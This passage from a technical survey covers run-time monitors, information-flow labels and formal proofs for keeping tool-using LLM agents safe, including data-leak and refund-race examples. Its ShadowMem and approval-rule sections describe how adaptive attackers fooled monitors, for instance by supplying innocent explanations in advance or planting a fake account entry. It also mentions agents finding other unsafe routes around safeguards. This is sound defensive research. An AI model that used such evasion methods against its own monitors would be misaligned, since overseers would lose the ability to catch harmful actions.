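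The objection is strong for such pieces but does not apply to every piece. Measuring uplift helps identify where it applies, because uplift counts only what the attacker could not have done without the strong model. The answer changes over time, since each better open model lets an attacker do more alone. A refusal that mattered in 2025, when the comparison was with a 7-billion-parameter model, may matter less now.

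The pieces of a forbidden task that anyone can look up are often ones that many honest people ask for, so blocking them turns those people away and does little to stop an attacker. It is better to block a piece that the task requires, that few honest users want, and that the attacker cannot easily get elsewhere. Some tasks have no such piece, and refusing individual requests then either does little to stop the attacker or turns away many honest users.

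## Monitoring whole histories at run time

An email to a supplier may be harmless at the start of a run but may leak payroll data if the agent sends it after reading the payroll file. If the earlier and later emails look alike, a check that examines each action separately can't distinguish them. A monitor that keeps a record of earlier steps can allow the first email and block the second. The record can be a single yes-or-no fact, labels on data or a written summary. Its form largely determines which harmful combinations the monitor catches and how much legitimate work it blocks.

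### Rules that depend on what came before

Financial firms applied such rules to people long before AI agents existed. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised one for market analysts. If a firm advises a bank and two competing oil companies, A and B, a new analyst may open any file. After opening A's file, the analyst may still open the bank's but not B's. If the analyst had started with B, the rule would have blocked access to A's file instead. The system can't decide whether to allow a request from a fixed label on the file, so it has to store who has read what.

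Restricting reading is not enough, because an analyst who has read A's plans could copy them into the bank's file, where a colleague who advises B would find them. Brewer and Nash therefore add a strict rule that users may write to a company's file only if they cannot read another company's undisguised data. Under this rule, an agent that has read two clients' files could write to neither.

The record also has to follow the person from one program to another. Otherwise an analyst who has opened A's file could open B's from a second program. An agent platform that starts a new record for each session or subagent has the same gap. Monitoring across accounts is harder because the operator first has to work out which accounts belong together. The rule can also leave a file that nobody may read. If five analysts advise five competing car makers and all five open A's file, none of them may read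 B's.

Separation of duty requires different people to carry out different steps of a sensitive operation, such as requesting a payment and approving it. A monitor enforces this by recording who requested each payment and rejecting that person's approval of it. Two agents working for the same user should count as one person. The approval also has to name the payee and the amount, or an agent could obtain approval for a $50 payment and use it to make a $5,000 payment.

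### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation can enforce only safety properties. These are policies under which each run can be judged by itself, and every violation happens at a definite step that nothing later can repair. One example is "Refunds in this run never exceed the budget". Basin and colleagues (2012) point out that history-based access rules also qualify.

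A ban on information flow is not a safety property because, as with the scheduling assistant, whether an output depends on a secret is a fact about several possible runs. A requirement that every request eventually get an answer is not a safety property either, since the answer could still come later. Adding a deadline makes this requirement a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop steps cannot keep the deadline from passing.

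In practice, a monitor prevents leaks by enforcing a stricter policy that it can check, such as a ban on all outside email after the agent reads private data, which also blocks harmless emails. Unlike the capabilities they watch, monitors combine safely. Schneider shows that two monitors running together enforce both policies. But a monitor can stop only steps that pass through it, so it cannot stop a person from forwarding a file by hand or an approval from expiring.

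### A monitor with three states

Schneider describes enforceable policies with security automata, which consist of states and rules for moving between them. The automaton below enforces "no external sending after reading private data". The monitor blocks any step that would lead to the Violation state.

| Current state | After a private read | After an external send | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
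| Clean | Exposed | Clean | Clean |
| Exposed | Exposed | Violation | Exposed |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

Here is how it handles a short run.

| Step | State before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email a supplier to ask for prices | Clean | Allowed, stays Clean |
| Read the payroll file | Clean | Allowed, moves to Exposed |
| Save a budget summary locally | Exposed | Allowed, stays Exposed |
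| Email the supplier a thank-you note | Exposed | Refused |

The thank-you note contains nothing from the payroll file, but the monitor still blocks the note because it has recorded only that the agent read private data during the run.

### When two calls run at once

If an agent asks, in a single response, to copy the payroll file into a report folder and to email that folder to the supplier, the result depends on when the monitor updates its state.

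| Event | Update after the call returns | Update before the call starts |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor checks the copy | Allows it, state still Clean | Allows it, state now Exposed |
| Monitor checks the email | Allows it | Refuses it |
| Copy finishes | State becomes Exposed | State stays Exposed |
| Email tool collects the folder | Payroll file leaves the company | Never runs |

The late update creates a check-to-use gap in the monitor itself. To close it, the monitor must check an action and reserve the state change in one indivisible step, much as a commit guard does for a write.

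Reserving the private read does not help if the monitor checks the email first. The monitor would correctly allow the email in the Clean state and then allow the copy, but a slow email tool might still pick up the payroll file. The monitor therefore also has to delay private reads until every external send it has allowed is complete. If a read fails, the monitor can return to Clean only if there is proof that no data came back, and a timeout is not proof.

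### How taint labels spread

The Exposed state is a taint label on the whole session. The label is never removed, so long sessions nearly always end up with it. If each read has an independent 5% chance of accessing something private, the chance that the session is tainted is 64% after 20 reads and 92% after 50.

*SAFE-Mem* (2026) measures how much useful recall an agent loses when its long-term memory uses coarse labels to mark content from untrusted sources. With GPT-5.6-terra, 26.7% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Withholding everything derived from outside content cut this to 2.7%, but recall of what users had asked the agent to remember fell to 9.6%. When each sentence was labelled separately, 2.6% of attacks succeeded and recall was 86.3%. With the older GPT-4o-mini, more attacks succeeded under the sentence-level labels (6.2%) than under the coarse ones (2.4%).

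*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels each value with a list of permitted destinations. Anything built from several values may go only to destinations on all their lists. Suppose a confidential memo may go to local files and internal chat, while a public price list may also go to outside email. A summary of both may go only to local files and internal chat, but the agent can still email the price list itself, which a session label would block.

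Language models make such labels hard to apply. If the memo and the price list are both in an agent's context, the next sentence it writes could draw on either, and nothing records which. A system that assumes the sentence draws on everything in the context ends up with a session label again. A system that looks for copied text will miss some paraphrases. Jiang, Yang and colleagues limit their claims to explicit movements of data that pass through their proxy, the software between the agent and its tools. They also assume the tools' declared policies are trustworthy.

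Some tasks require removing a label, which is called declassification. For example, the assistant that reconciles invoices is allowed to send an auditor the totals but not the raw rows. The totals inherit the rows' label because they are calculated from the rows, so somebody has to authorise a step that removes the label from the totals. A fixed program that adds up the rows is a better choice for this step than the agent, because planted text could persuade the agent that the raw rows are a summary.

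Brewer and Nash similarly let anyone read data that no longer reveals which company it describes. They assume that this anonymization works, which requires enough data to hide each company. Declassification can also bring back the aggregation problem. A program that may release any payroll total needs a record of earlier releases, or somebody could subtract one total from another to work out one person's salary.

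### The most restrictive set of tool policies

A system can also reject a combination of tools before the agent starts. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), which merges the policies of all the tools a session requests. Each policy states how sensitive the tool's data may be (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether the data may leave the organisation, which network zones the tool may run in and how long a session may last. It also lists security controls, such as a ban on crossing the organisation's boundary.

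DSCC merges the tools' policies by taking the strictest value of each item. For example, the document reader allows sessions of 48 hours and the code interpreter allows 12, so a session that uses both is limited to 12. DSCC rejects the session if the merged policy contradicts itself or if the tools together provide both access to Confidential data and a way to send data out.

The merging uses only maximums, minimums and intersections, so adding a tool can tighten the merged policy but never loosen it. This property is called monotonicity. It does not make approval of pairs sufficient. Suppose three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. Every pair shares a zone, but the three together have none. (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues describe zones as the only source of such failures. By their own rules, though, a tool that sends data out, a tool that handles Internal data and a tool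 whose policy forbids boundary crossing can also pass in pairs and fail together.)

The evaluation of DSCC used a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. In the default mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. In the looser taint mode, tools can handle more sensitive data as long as it stays inside the organisation.

| Combinations of policies | Blocked, default mode | Blocked, taint mode |
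|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 triples | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures follow directly from the labels in the catalogue and involve no attacks or user tasks. In taint mode, the 12 policies for internal tools can all be combined with each other, which allows 66 pairs. The three for public outbound tools can also be combined with each other, which allows three more. The email policy cannot be combined with any other. The remaining 51 of the 120 pairs, or 42.5%, are blocked. With this catalogue, an agent cannot read a wiki page and send an email in the same session, so the invoice assistant could not do its job.

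During a session, DSCC also tracks the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has read. Before each call, it compares that level with what the tool may do, and it ends the session if the call could let private data out. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues illustrate this with three scenarios. In one, an agent reads salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. Under the catalogue's labels, however, DSCC would reject all three sets of tools before the session began, including the set for a harmless scenario in which an agent reads public documents and posts a summary to Slack. The run-time check therefore adds little in this catalogue, except when a tool labelled Public returns private data.

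For long workflows, the paper suggests dividing the work into shorter chains and approving each separately. This is safe only if the data keeps its label from one chain to the next. DSCC accepts a starting label but assumes Public if nobody supplies one, so dividing a workflow without passing on the label would allow the kind of splitting that the system should prevent. DSCC would also allow the chain that destroys the last copy of a document, since every step uses internal tools and no data leaves.

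### Estimating the risk of a combination

Fixed labels mark every forbidden combination as equally bad. *Unsafe Only in Combination* instead estimates how much risk a combination adds beyond the risk of its parts. Its test method, CCL-Bench, turns existing security tests into matched variants with and without ingredients such as untrusted text, private data and an outbound tool.

A standard way to calculate the added risk of three ingredients U, P and O from such variants is

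r(UPO) − r(UP) − r(UO) − r(PO) + r(U) + r(P) + r(O) − r(none),

where r is the attack success rate. Suppose attacks succeed in 30% of tests with all three ingredients, 4% with any two, 1% with any one and none without them. The three-way interaction is 30 − 12 + 3 − 0 = 21 percentage points.

The accompanying safeguard, CAPSPLIT-IB, assigns weights to combinations and cut attack success from 27.03% to 1.18%. It looks for the smallest change to a tool call that avoids a dangerous combination. The only reported result on usefulness is that it preserved more context-dependent utility than defences based on data flow. The DSCC catalogue shows that a flow-based defence can block a great deal, so CAPSPLIT-IB could do better than one and still block a lot of legitimate work. The weights also depend on the combinations that the tests cover, and an agent may acquire a tool that no test included.

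### A written memory of the run

Labels and capability lists do not record what a user seems to be trying to do. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem (called MAGE in an earlier version), which keeps a written summary of this. ShadowMem uses a separate small model, whereas prompt-based defences tell the agent to review its own history. As a memory manager, the model updates the summary, which covers the user's apparent intent, any sensitive material and any resemblance to known attacks. As a judge, it reads the summary and the next proposed action, then approves or rejects the action.

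In one example, an agent finds a confidential strategy document, looks up a contact at another company and prepares to email the document to that person. The memory manager records the confidential marking and then the contact's employer. The judge approves the two searches and rejects the email. During training, part of the reward for each memory update depended on the accuracy of later verdicts, which encouraged the model to keep details that matter only several steps later.

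On STAC's tool chains, with GPT-5.1 as the agent, ShadowMem cut attack success from 100% to 8.3% and let 94.4% of harmless tasks finish. The test was small, with only 18 harmless tasks remaining after training, so 94.4% means that 17 finished (95% interval 73% to almost 100%). The attack success rates across the monitor versions compared are all multiples of 1/24, so 8.3% is probably 2 successful attacks out of 24 (95% interval 1% to 27%). A separate breakdown by attack length, apparently based on more cases, gives success rates of about 4.6% to 10.0%.

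| Version of the monitor | Attack success | Harmless tasks finished | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge reading the full history | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Untrained memory and judge | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Trained memory and judge | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

The untrained version stopped every attack by rejecting everything, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false blocks. The judge with the full history had all the information that went into the summary, and it did worse by only about two attacks and three harmless tasks. That difference is too small to show reliably that summarising improves accuracy. The evidence that summarising saves tokens is clearer.

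The current version of ShadowMem was also tested against attackers who adapt. When the attacker wrote messages designed to mislead both the memory manager and the judge, attack success rose to 12.5%. A stronger attacker, built on GPT-5.5, could read the judge's reasons after each refusal and succeeded 16.7% of the time. When it could also read the memory, it succeeded 25.0% of the time. Each increase amounts to one or two cases. In one successful attack, the attacker wanted to delete a confidential document and supplied innocent explanations in advance for the facts that the memory manager would record. For example, it claimed that an approved copy existed elsewhere.

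Nothing in the run contradicted that claim, so looking for the other copy would have helped more than a better summary of the run, which would not have helped at all. A monitor that only reads the trace should not be the last safeguard before a deletion when the system that holds the files can check for the other copy directly.

### General rules on recorded runs

Written rules are easier to inspect than a trained judge. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five general ones on recorded runs, using an existing monitoring program. The rules cover irreversible actions, disabling protections, payments, sending data out and changing device settings. Each rule requires an earlier approval. The rule for irreversible actions is

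□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a)),

where □ means "at every moment" and ♦ means "at some earlier moment".

The rules flagged 347 of 483 STAC chains (71.8%) and 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

These results provide little evidence about the value of history, because the recordings contain almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs has one, and only three STAC chains have one before the harmful step. The rules therefore flagged nearly every action of a risky type, as a per-action check would. Approvals are rare because of how the benchmarks are designed. In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message at the start and cannot approve anything later. By contrast, in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the customer gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

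Recording more approvals would probably reduce false alarms, but it could also let more attacks through. In STAC, the user is the attacker and would approve the final step. An approval rule protects against such a user only if someone else has to approve, a requirement known as separation of duty.

The recordings were more useful for a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rule cut alarms on harmless runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%.

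An attacker may be able to write to the history such a rule relies on. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account entry for the attacker, the monitor cleared 94% of the 403 banking runs it had flagged. They then changed the rule to count a payee as known only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer cleared any run, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup could still defeat the rule.

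### Comparing the methods

| Method | Information it uses | What somebody must supply | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Wall | Who has read which company's data | Lists of competitors, reliable identities | Knowledge gained outside the system |
| Three-state automaton | Whether a private read has occurred | Which reads are private and which sends are external | Blocks harmless messages after one private read |
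| Labels on each value | Where each piece of data came from | Labels for sources, rules for removing them | Text a model writes from mixed sources |
| DSCC | Tool policies and the most sensitive item read | A policy for every tool, a label for every resource | Blocks mixed work, allows harmful deletions |
| CAPSPLIT-IB | Which capabilities an action would combine | Tests that reveal the dangerous combinations | Combinations missing from the tests |
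| ShadowMem | A summary of the run | Labelled runs for training | False claims that nothing in the run contradicts |
| Approval rules | Action types and earlier approvals | A trustworthy record of approvals | Missing approvals, or an attacker who can approve |

A plan-level verifier reviews the steps before any of them runs, so it lacks the tool results that most of these methods use. None of the methods covers what happens after data has reached someone outside.

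### How many alerts are real

If attacks are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more alerts than the attacks do. Let p be the share of runs that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the monitor flags and f the share of harmless runs that it flags. The share of alerts that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

If one run in 1,000 is an attack, the general rules, which flag 71.8% of attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs, would flag 718 of the 1,000 attacks in a million runs and about 292,700 of the 999,000 harmless runs. Only about one alert in 400 would be real. The two rates come from different collections of runs, but using AgentDojo for both changes the result only slightly. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules better suited to selecting runs for human review than to blocking actions. At two minutes per alert, a reviewer would spend more than 13 hours for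 each attack found.

Better detection would barely help, because a monitor that caught every attack but kept the same false-alarm rate would still raise about 294 alerts for each real one. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, or one in 1,400 harmless runs. On a service where one run in 20 is an attack, about one in nine alerts from the general rules would already be real.

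Showing that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low enough takes many harmless runs. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent harmless runs, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below one in 1,400 would therefore take about 4,200 harmless runs without a false alarm. The general rules' headline rate comes from 123 harmless runs, and ShadowMem's test on tool chains included 18.

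## Proving that concurrent components are safe together

A proof can cover every run of a set of concurrent components, including orders of steps that testing never produced. People can often build such a proof one component at a time. Spera's theorem does not rule out this approach, because each component's proof also includes what that component needs from the others.

### When one agent's step breaks another's proof

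In 1976, Susan Owicki and David Gries published a method for proving that programs with shared data work correctly. The first stage is a separate proof for each program, with an assertion that must hold at each point between steps. The second stage is a check that no step of one program can make an assertion in another program's proof false. If P is an assertion in program A's proof, and program B takes step s only when the condition pre(s) holds, then P must still hold after s whenever P and pre(s) both held before it.

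The two refund agents fail this check. After agent A reads the $400 balance and before it pays $300, its proof relies on the assertion "at least $300 remains". Agent B's proof relies on the same assertion, so B may pay $300 while both assertions are true. B's payment leaves $100, which makes A's assertion false.

A conditional write repairs both proofs. If the database checks the balance and deducts the refund in one indivisible step, no other step can come between the check and the deduction. Both proofs then require only that the balance is not negative between steps, and each agent's deduction preserves that condition.

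For n agents with k assertions and m steps each, the second stage takes n(n − 1)km checks. Five agents with ten assertions and ten steps each would need 2,000. Changing one agent means checking it against all the others again.

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe a similar fault within an AI agent's context, where the result of a successful check may remain after an edit has invalidated its evidence. Under their rules, a system may act on a message only if the evidence is still current and the system has authority to make the change.

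### Stating what each component relies on

Cliff Jones's 1981 Oxford thesis made the proofs more independent by adding two conditions to each program. The rely condition describes the changes that other programs may make between the program's steps, and the guarantee condition limits the changes the program itself may make. The programs are safe to combine if each one's guarantee satisfies every other's rely condition.

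*Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency* (2026) gives an example in which programs remove numbers from a shared set. Each program relies on the others never adding numbers and guarantees that it won't add any itself, so they can all run together, however many there are. In the refund case, A relies on nobody else lowering the balance. B guarantees only that it will never take more than $300 at a time, which does not satisfy A's rely condition.

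One solution is to split the budget into $300 for A and $100 for B. A then relies only on nobody else spending its $300, which B can guarantee. Developers can verify and change each agent separately, but B has to refuse a $150 refund even if A spends nothing. With a conditional write, the agents can share the whole budget, because the only guarantee each needs from the other is that it won't make a nonnegative balance negative.

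Sometimes a rely condition refers to something that only one component tracks. *The Complexity of Interference* (2026) discusses a garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a running program no longer needs. The collector relies on a condition about the set of memory cells it treats as safe, but the program has no record of that set. The solution is to prove that the program's changes satisfy the condition for every set with certain properties, including the collector's. An agent with a private list of records it has already checked could need a similar proof.

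The assume-guarantee rule extends this approach beyond shared memory. If B ensures P, and A ensures G whenever P holds, then A and B together ensure G. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), a policy service must supply valid authorization information and an agent must keep refunds within the authorized limit. The agent meets its contract if every possible run either keeps the guarantee or violates the assumption, so exceeding the limit when the service has failed does not breach the contract.

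For this reason, the ContrAgent system records failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees. It blocks actions that would permanently violate an assumption or a guarantee. ContrAgent checks runs as they happen and proves nothing about what the model will do. Each of its counters also covers only one session, so two refund agents in separate sessions could each respect a $400 limit and together exceed it.

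Circular reasoning, where each component's guarantee assumes the other's, works for safety properties if each guarantee depends only on what the other component did at earlier steps. Suppose A guarantees to spend at most $200 in total as long as B has so far spent at most $200, and B guarantees the same with the roles reversed. Neither can be the first to exceed $200, so both stay within the limit. Circular reasoning can fail for guarantees that something will eventually happen. Suppose A guarantees to pay eventually if B eventually confirms, and B guarantees to confirm eventually if A eventually pays. Both can wait forever without breaking their guarantees, so the payment may never happen.

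### Why secrecy is harder

A system satisfies noninterference if its confidential inputs do not affect what an outside observer can see. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy a version of this condition but violate it when connected.

In a similar example, agent A receives confidential complaints. A and agent B also send each other confidential messages. Each sends a random number of them, equally likely to be odd or even. When they stop, A publishes whether its total number of complaints and messages was odd or even. B, which receives no complaints, publishes whether the number of messages was odd or even.

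Neither announcement reveals anything by itself, because the random number of messages hides the number of complaints. But both agents counted the same messages. If there were three messages and one complaint, A publishes "even" and B publishes "odd". The difference shows that an odd number of complaints arrived.

As with the scheduling assistant, you can see the leak only by comparing possible runs. In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named conditions that depend on such comparisons hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of traces, so you have to judge all of a system's possible traces together.

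Removing some of a system's possible runs can never make it violate a safety property, but it can destroy secrecy. For example, if A and B always sent exactly two messages each, the system would have fewer possible runs, and A's announcement alone would reveal whether the number of complaints was odd.

In the 1990s, John McLean showed that secrecy conditions of this kind fall outside the standard theory for combining ordinary properties, and worked out which ways of connecting components preserve which conditions. McCullough had already proposed a stricter condition, called restrictiveness, that still holds when components that meet it are connected. People can therefore prove secrecy one component at a time, but each component has to meet a stronger requirement than it would if used alone.

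### Searching every order of steps

One can describe the components in a formal language and have a model checker search every order in which their steps could occur, instead of writing a proof by hand. Two actors with ten steps each can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 orders. Three such actors can interleave in 30!/(10!)³, or about 5.6 trillion, orders. At a million orders per second, checking them all would take about 64 days.

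A model checker can avoid most of this work by skipping states it has already visited. Two actors with ten steps each have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, and three have 1,331. But seven have more than 19 million, and the possible values of the shared data multiply these numbers further.

Partial-order reduction skips orders that differ only in the sequence of independent steps. If both refund agents subtract from the balance, swapping the two reads or the two writes changes nothing. The six orders therefore reduce to three cases: A finishes before B starts, B finishes before A starts, or they overlap. The reduction is valid only if the steps are independent, which is hard to establish for a tool with undeclared side effects.

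Limiting the number of switches between actors also reduces the search. Of the 184,756 orders, only 182 have three switches or fewer. Two switches are enough to expose the refund race: A reads, B reads and pays, then A pays. But a search limited this way proves nothing about orders with more switches.

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the model checker TLC to repair protocols for teams of agents. For each of 48 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a protocol that specified which agents could take which locks and exchange which messages. TLC searched the protocol for deadlocks and similar faults, and Claude repaired it whenever TLC found one. Thirty protocols passed the first check, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. In one seven-agent task, a coordinating agent stopped before another agent had finished its revisions, which left three others stuck. TLC searched the repaired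 protocol's 7.7 million states in 45 seconds.

Agents given these protocols still got stuck sometimes. Xia and colleagues put each agent's part of the protocol into its instructions and added a monitor that rejected undeclared messages and locks. With GPT-5 mini, 8.8% of runs ended with agents blocking one another, compared with 21.1% without the monitor. In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, repairing the protocols cut this rate from 31.1% to 14.1%. TLC had found no deadlock in the final protocols, at least with limited message queues, but agents departed from the order of steps, which the monitor did not enforce.

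Stricter enforcement reduced blocking but left more work unfinished. When a mediator handled all locks and messages, 4.5% of runs got stuck, but only 44.7% met every objective, compared with 81.5% under the monitor. The mediator could not adapt when a tool failed.

### Proofs that cover every possible proposal

The methods of Owicki, Gries and Jones apply to programs with known steps. A language model does not follow such a program, so it might read a balance of $400 and then issue a request to refund $5,000.

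The tool layer, however, is ordinary software with a fixed list of operations. A proof can allow for agents that call any tool with any arguments at any time, as long as it shows that every tool call preserves the invariant. If the invariant holds at the start and each call takes effect in one indivisible step, the invariant survives any sequence of calls from any number of agents. The number of proofs grows with the number of tools, not with the number of ways to combine or order them.

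Developers can use AI to help check the tools' code. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose contracts for individual functions and a model checker tests the code against them. Dividing the work this way let the system check programs too large to analyse as a whole, and it found bugs in real drivers.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves a result of this kind for an architecture called Agentic Redux. Agents can only propose changes to the shared state, and a single component called the meta-agent carries them out. It calculates the state each proposal would produce, checks that state against every declared invariant, and then commits the change, rejects it or refers it to a person. With $400 left, it would accept the first $300 refund to arrive and reject the second, which would leave a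 balance of −$200.

Sterling designed the architecture for drug-test billing under Arizona's Medicaid programme. A patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days can have three definitive laboratory tests in 90 days. After a positive result, the limit is one in seven days. Suppose a patient has a definitive test on March 23, and a simpler test detects opioids on March 26. A billing agent that still has the patient's old status would approve a second definitive test that day, but the programme would not pay for it. The meta-agent has both the new status and the test history, so it can refuse the second test.

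Sterling's main theorem states that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, so does every reachable state, regardless of model outputs, tool replies and scheduling choices. The proof is by induction. Only an approved proposal can change the state, and the meta-agent approves a proposal only after checking the state it would produce. This rules out write skew, which Sterling defines as any violation of an invariant that no single agent has enough information to check. A language model wrote about 90% of the formal appendix, but this argument is short enough to check by hand.

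The theorem assumes that only the meta-agent can change the state, that it considers one proposal at a time, and that it can evaluate each invariant from the current state alone. A rule such as "no outside email after reading private data" therefore works only if the state records that the agent has read private data. In versions with a human supervisor, the supervisor may approve changes that violate the invariants. The theorem also covers only the recorded state, so every invariant may still hold even if a payment provider sends a recorded refund twice.

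### Verified detectors and faults in real frameworks

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* models an agent's operation as a read, a period of generation and a write. It defines four main faults.

| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent writes a result based on a value that another agent has since changed |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the call |
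| Causal cascade | The system undoes one agent's work but keeps another agent's work that depended on it |
| Tool-effect reordering | Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent requested |

Verus, which checks proofs about Rust programs, confirmed 274 statements about these faults. Three of the four detectors flag exactly the histories that match their definitions. The fourth detects every causal cascade but can also flag harmless values that are missing from the log.

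Verus also verified that locking and serializable snapshot isolation, the method behind PostgreSQL's serializable transactions, prevent stale generation. Ordinary snapshot isolation prevents it only if every operation writes something. In a test with three agents handling support tickets, stale generation still occurred in 3% of sessions because one agent read an old ticket and passed on a conclusion without writing anything, which skipped the check.

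These proofs hold whatever values the model writes. They rely on the proof checker and its library, two assumptions about how the software encodes data, and the correct behaviour of Rust's locks.

The paper also reproduces faults in widely used software. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list disappeared at the end of a run because a later step replaced it with an empty value. The application uses the framework LangGraph, which by default keeps only the last value written to a shared field. Adding a rule for merging values preserved the list, but the fix conflicted with another component that defined the same field differently. In Letta, another agent framework, four agents added items to a shared plan over six rounds, and 18 of the 24 additions were lost.

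LangGraph's standard tool runner starts all the tool calls in a model's response at the same time. In a test with simulated tools, GPT-4o mini had to create a database, fill it and then enable live traffic. It requested dependent steps together in all 30 trials, and the steps took effect out of order in 22 of them. The runner returned the results in the requested order, so the conversation history looked correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and never triggered the fault. Running each response's calls in the requested order eliminated the fault for every model.

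These cases show that the faults occur in real software, but not how often. The detector found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs from a public collection, but few of those runs had agents sharing data in a way that could produce it. Stale data also doesn't always affect an agent's decision. When the researcher gave agents the current value and asked again, a reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, while an editor's changed in none of 100.

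Prevention usually added little cost. Serializable snapshot isolation had no measurable effect on cost in most comparisons, although one workload used about 8% more tokens in a more sensitive comparison. Locking raised the cost of the support-ticket task by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but added little elsewhere. In a test with heavy conflict, each cancelled operation required roughly one extra generation, which may help explain the high overhead of restarts that Lyu and colleagues found.

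### Rules that nobody declared

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof covers only declared invariants. The condition guard in ShiftGuard missed undeclared hazards, and a proof based on the same conditions would miss them too.

Even a sensible invariant can fail to prevent harm. Suppose developers prove that the refund balance never becomes negative, but the refund tool accepts negative amounts. An agent requests a refund of −$1,000, no money moves, and the recorded balance rises from $400 to $1,400. The company can then pay out $1,400 in real refunds without violating the invariant.

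Having a language model write the formal rules does not yet solve this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to check that a translation matches the intended policy.

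A safety proof also doesn't show that the work will get done. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) gives the example of a program that loops forever without changing anything. The program satisfies a rely-guarantee specification even if the required final result is impossible, because it never finishes. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often found other unsafe routes.

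One reply is that people can inspect and extend a written list of invariants. Sterling suggests following a patient or other case through its life cycle and asking an expert at each step which changes to forbid. *Soteria* (2026) allows rules about whole traces as well as conditions on individual tools, so developers can also forbid harmful sequences. Once they add a rule and prove that the tools enforce it, the rule holds for every order of steps, including orders nobody has tested.

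Serializability offers stronger protection against races, because it can preserve rules that nobody wrote down. If each agent, working alone from any state that satisfies a rule, would keep that rule satisfied, then a serializable run of all the agents will too, because its result matches running them one at a time in some order. This requires every relevant read and write to go through the system that enforces serializability. Serializability does not prevent the negative refund or a harmful chain of tool calls, because one agent working alone can cause either.

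When a questioner combines answers harmfully outside the system, no invariant can refer to what they have written down. But the system can store a running total of the privacy loss from its answers, and an operator could declare a limit on that total and prove that no tool pushes the total past it. The proof would cover every order of questions from any number of people, though only for answers that the operator's own tools release.
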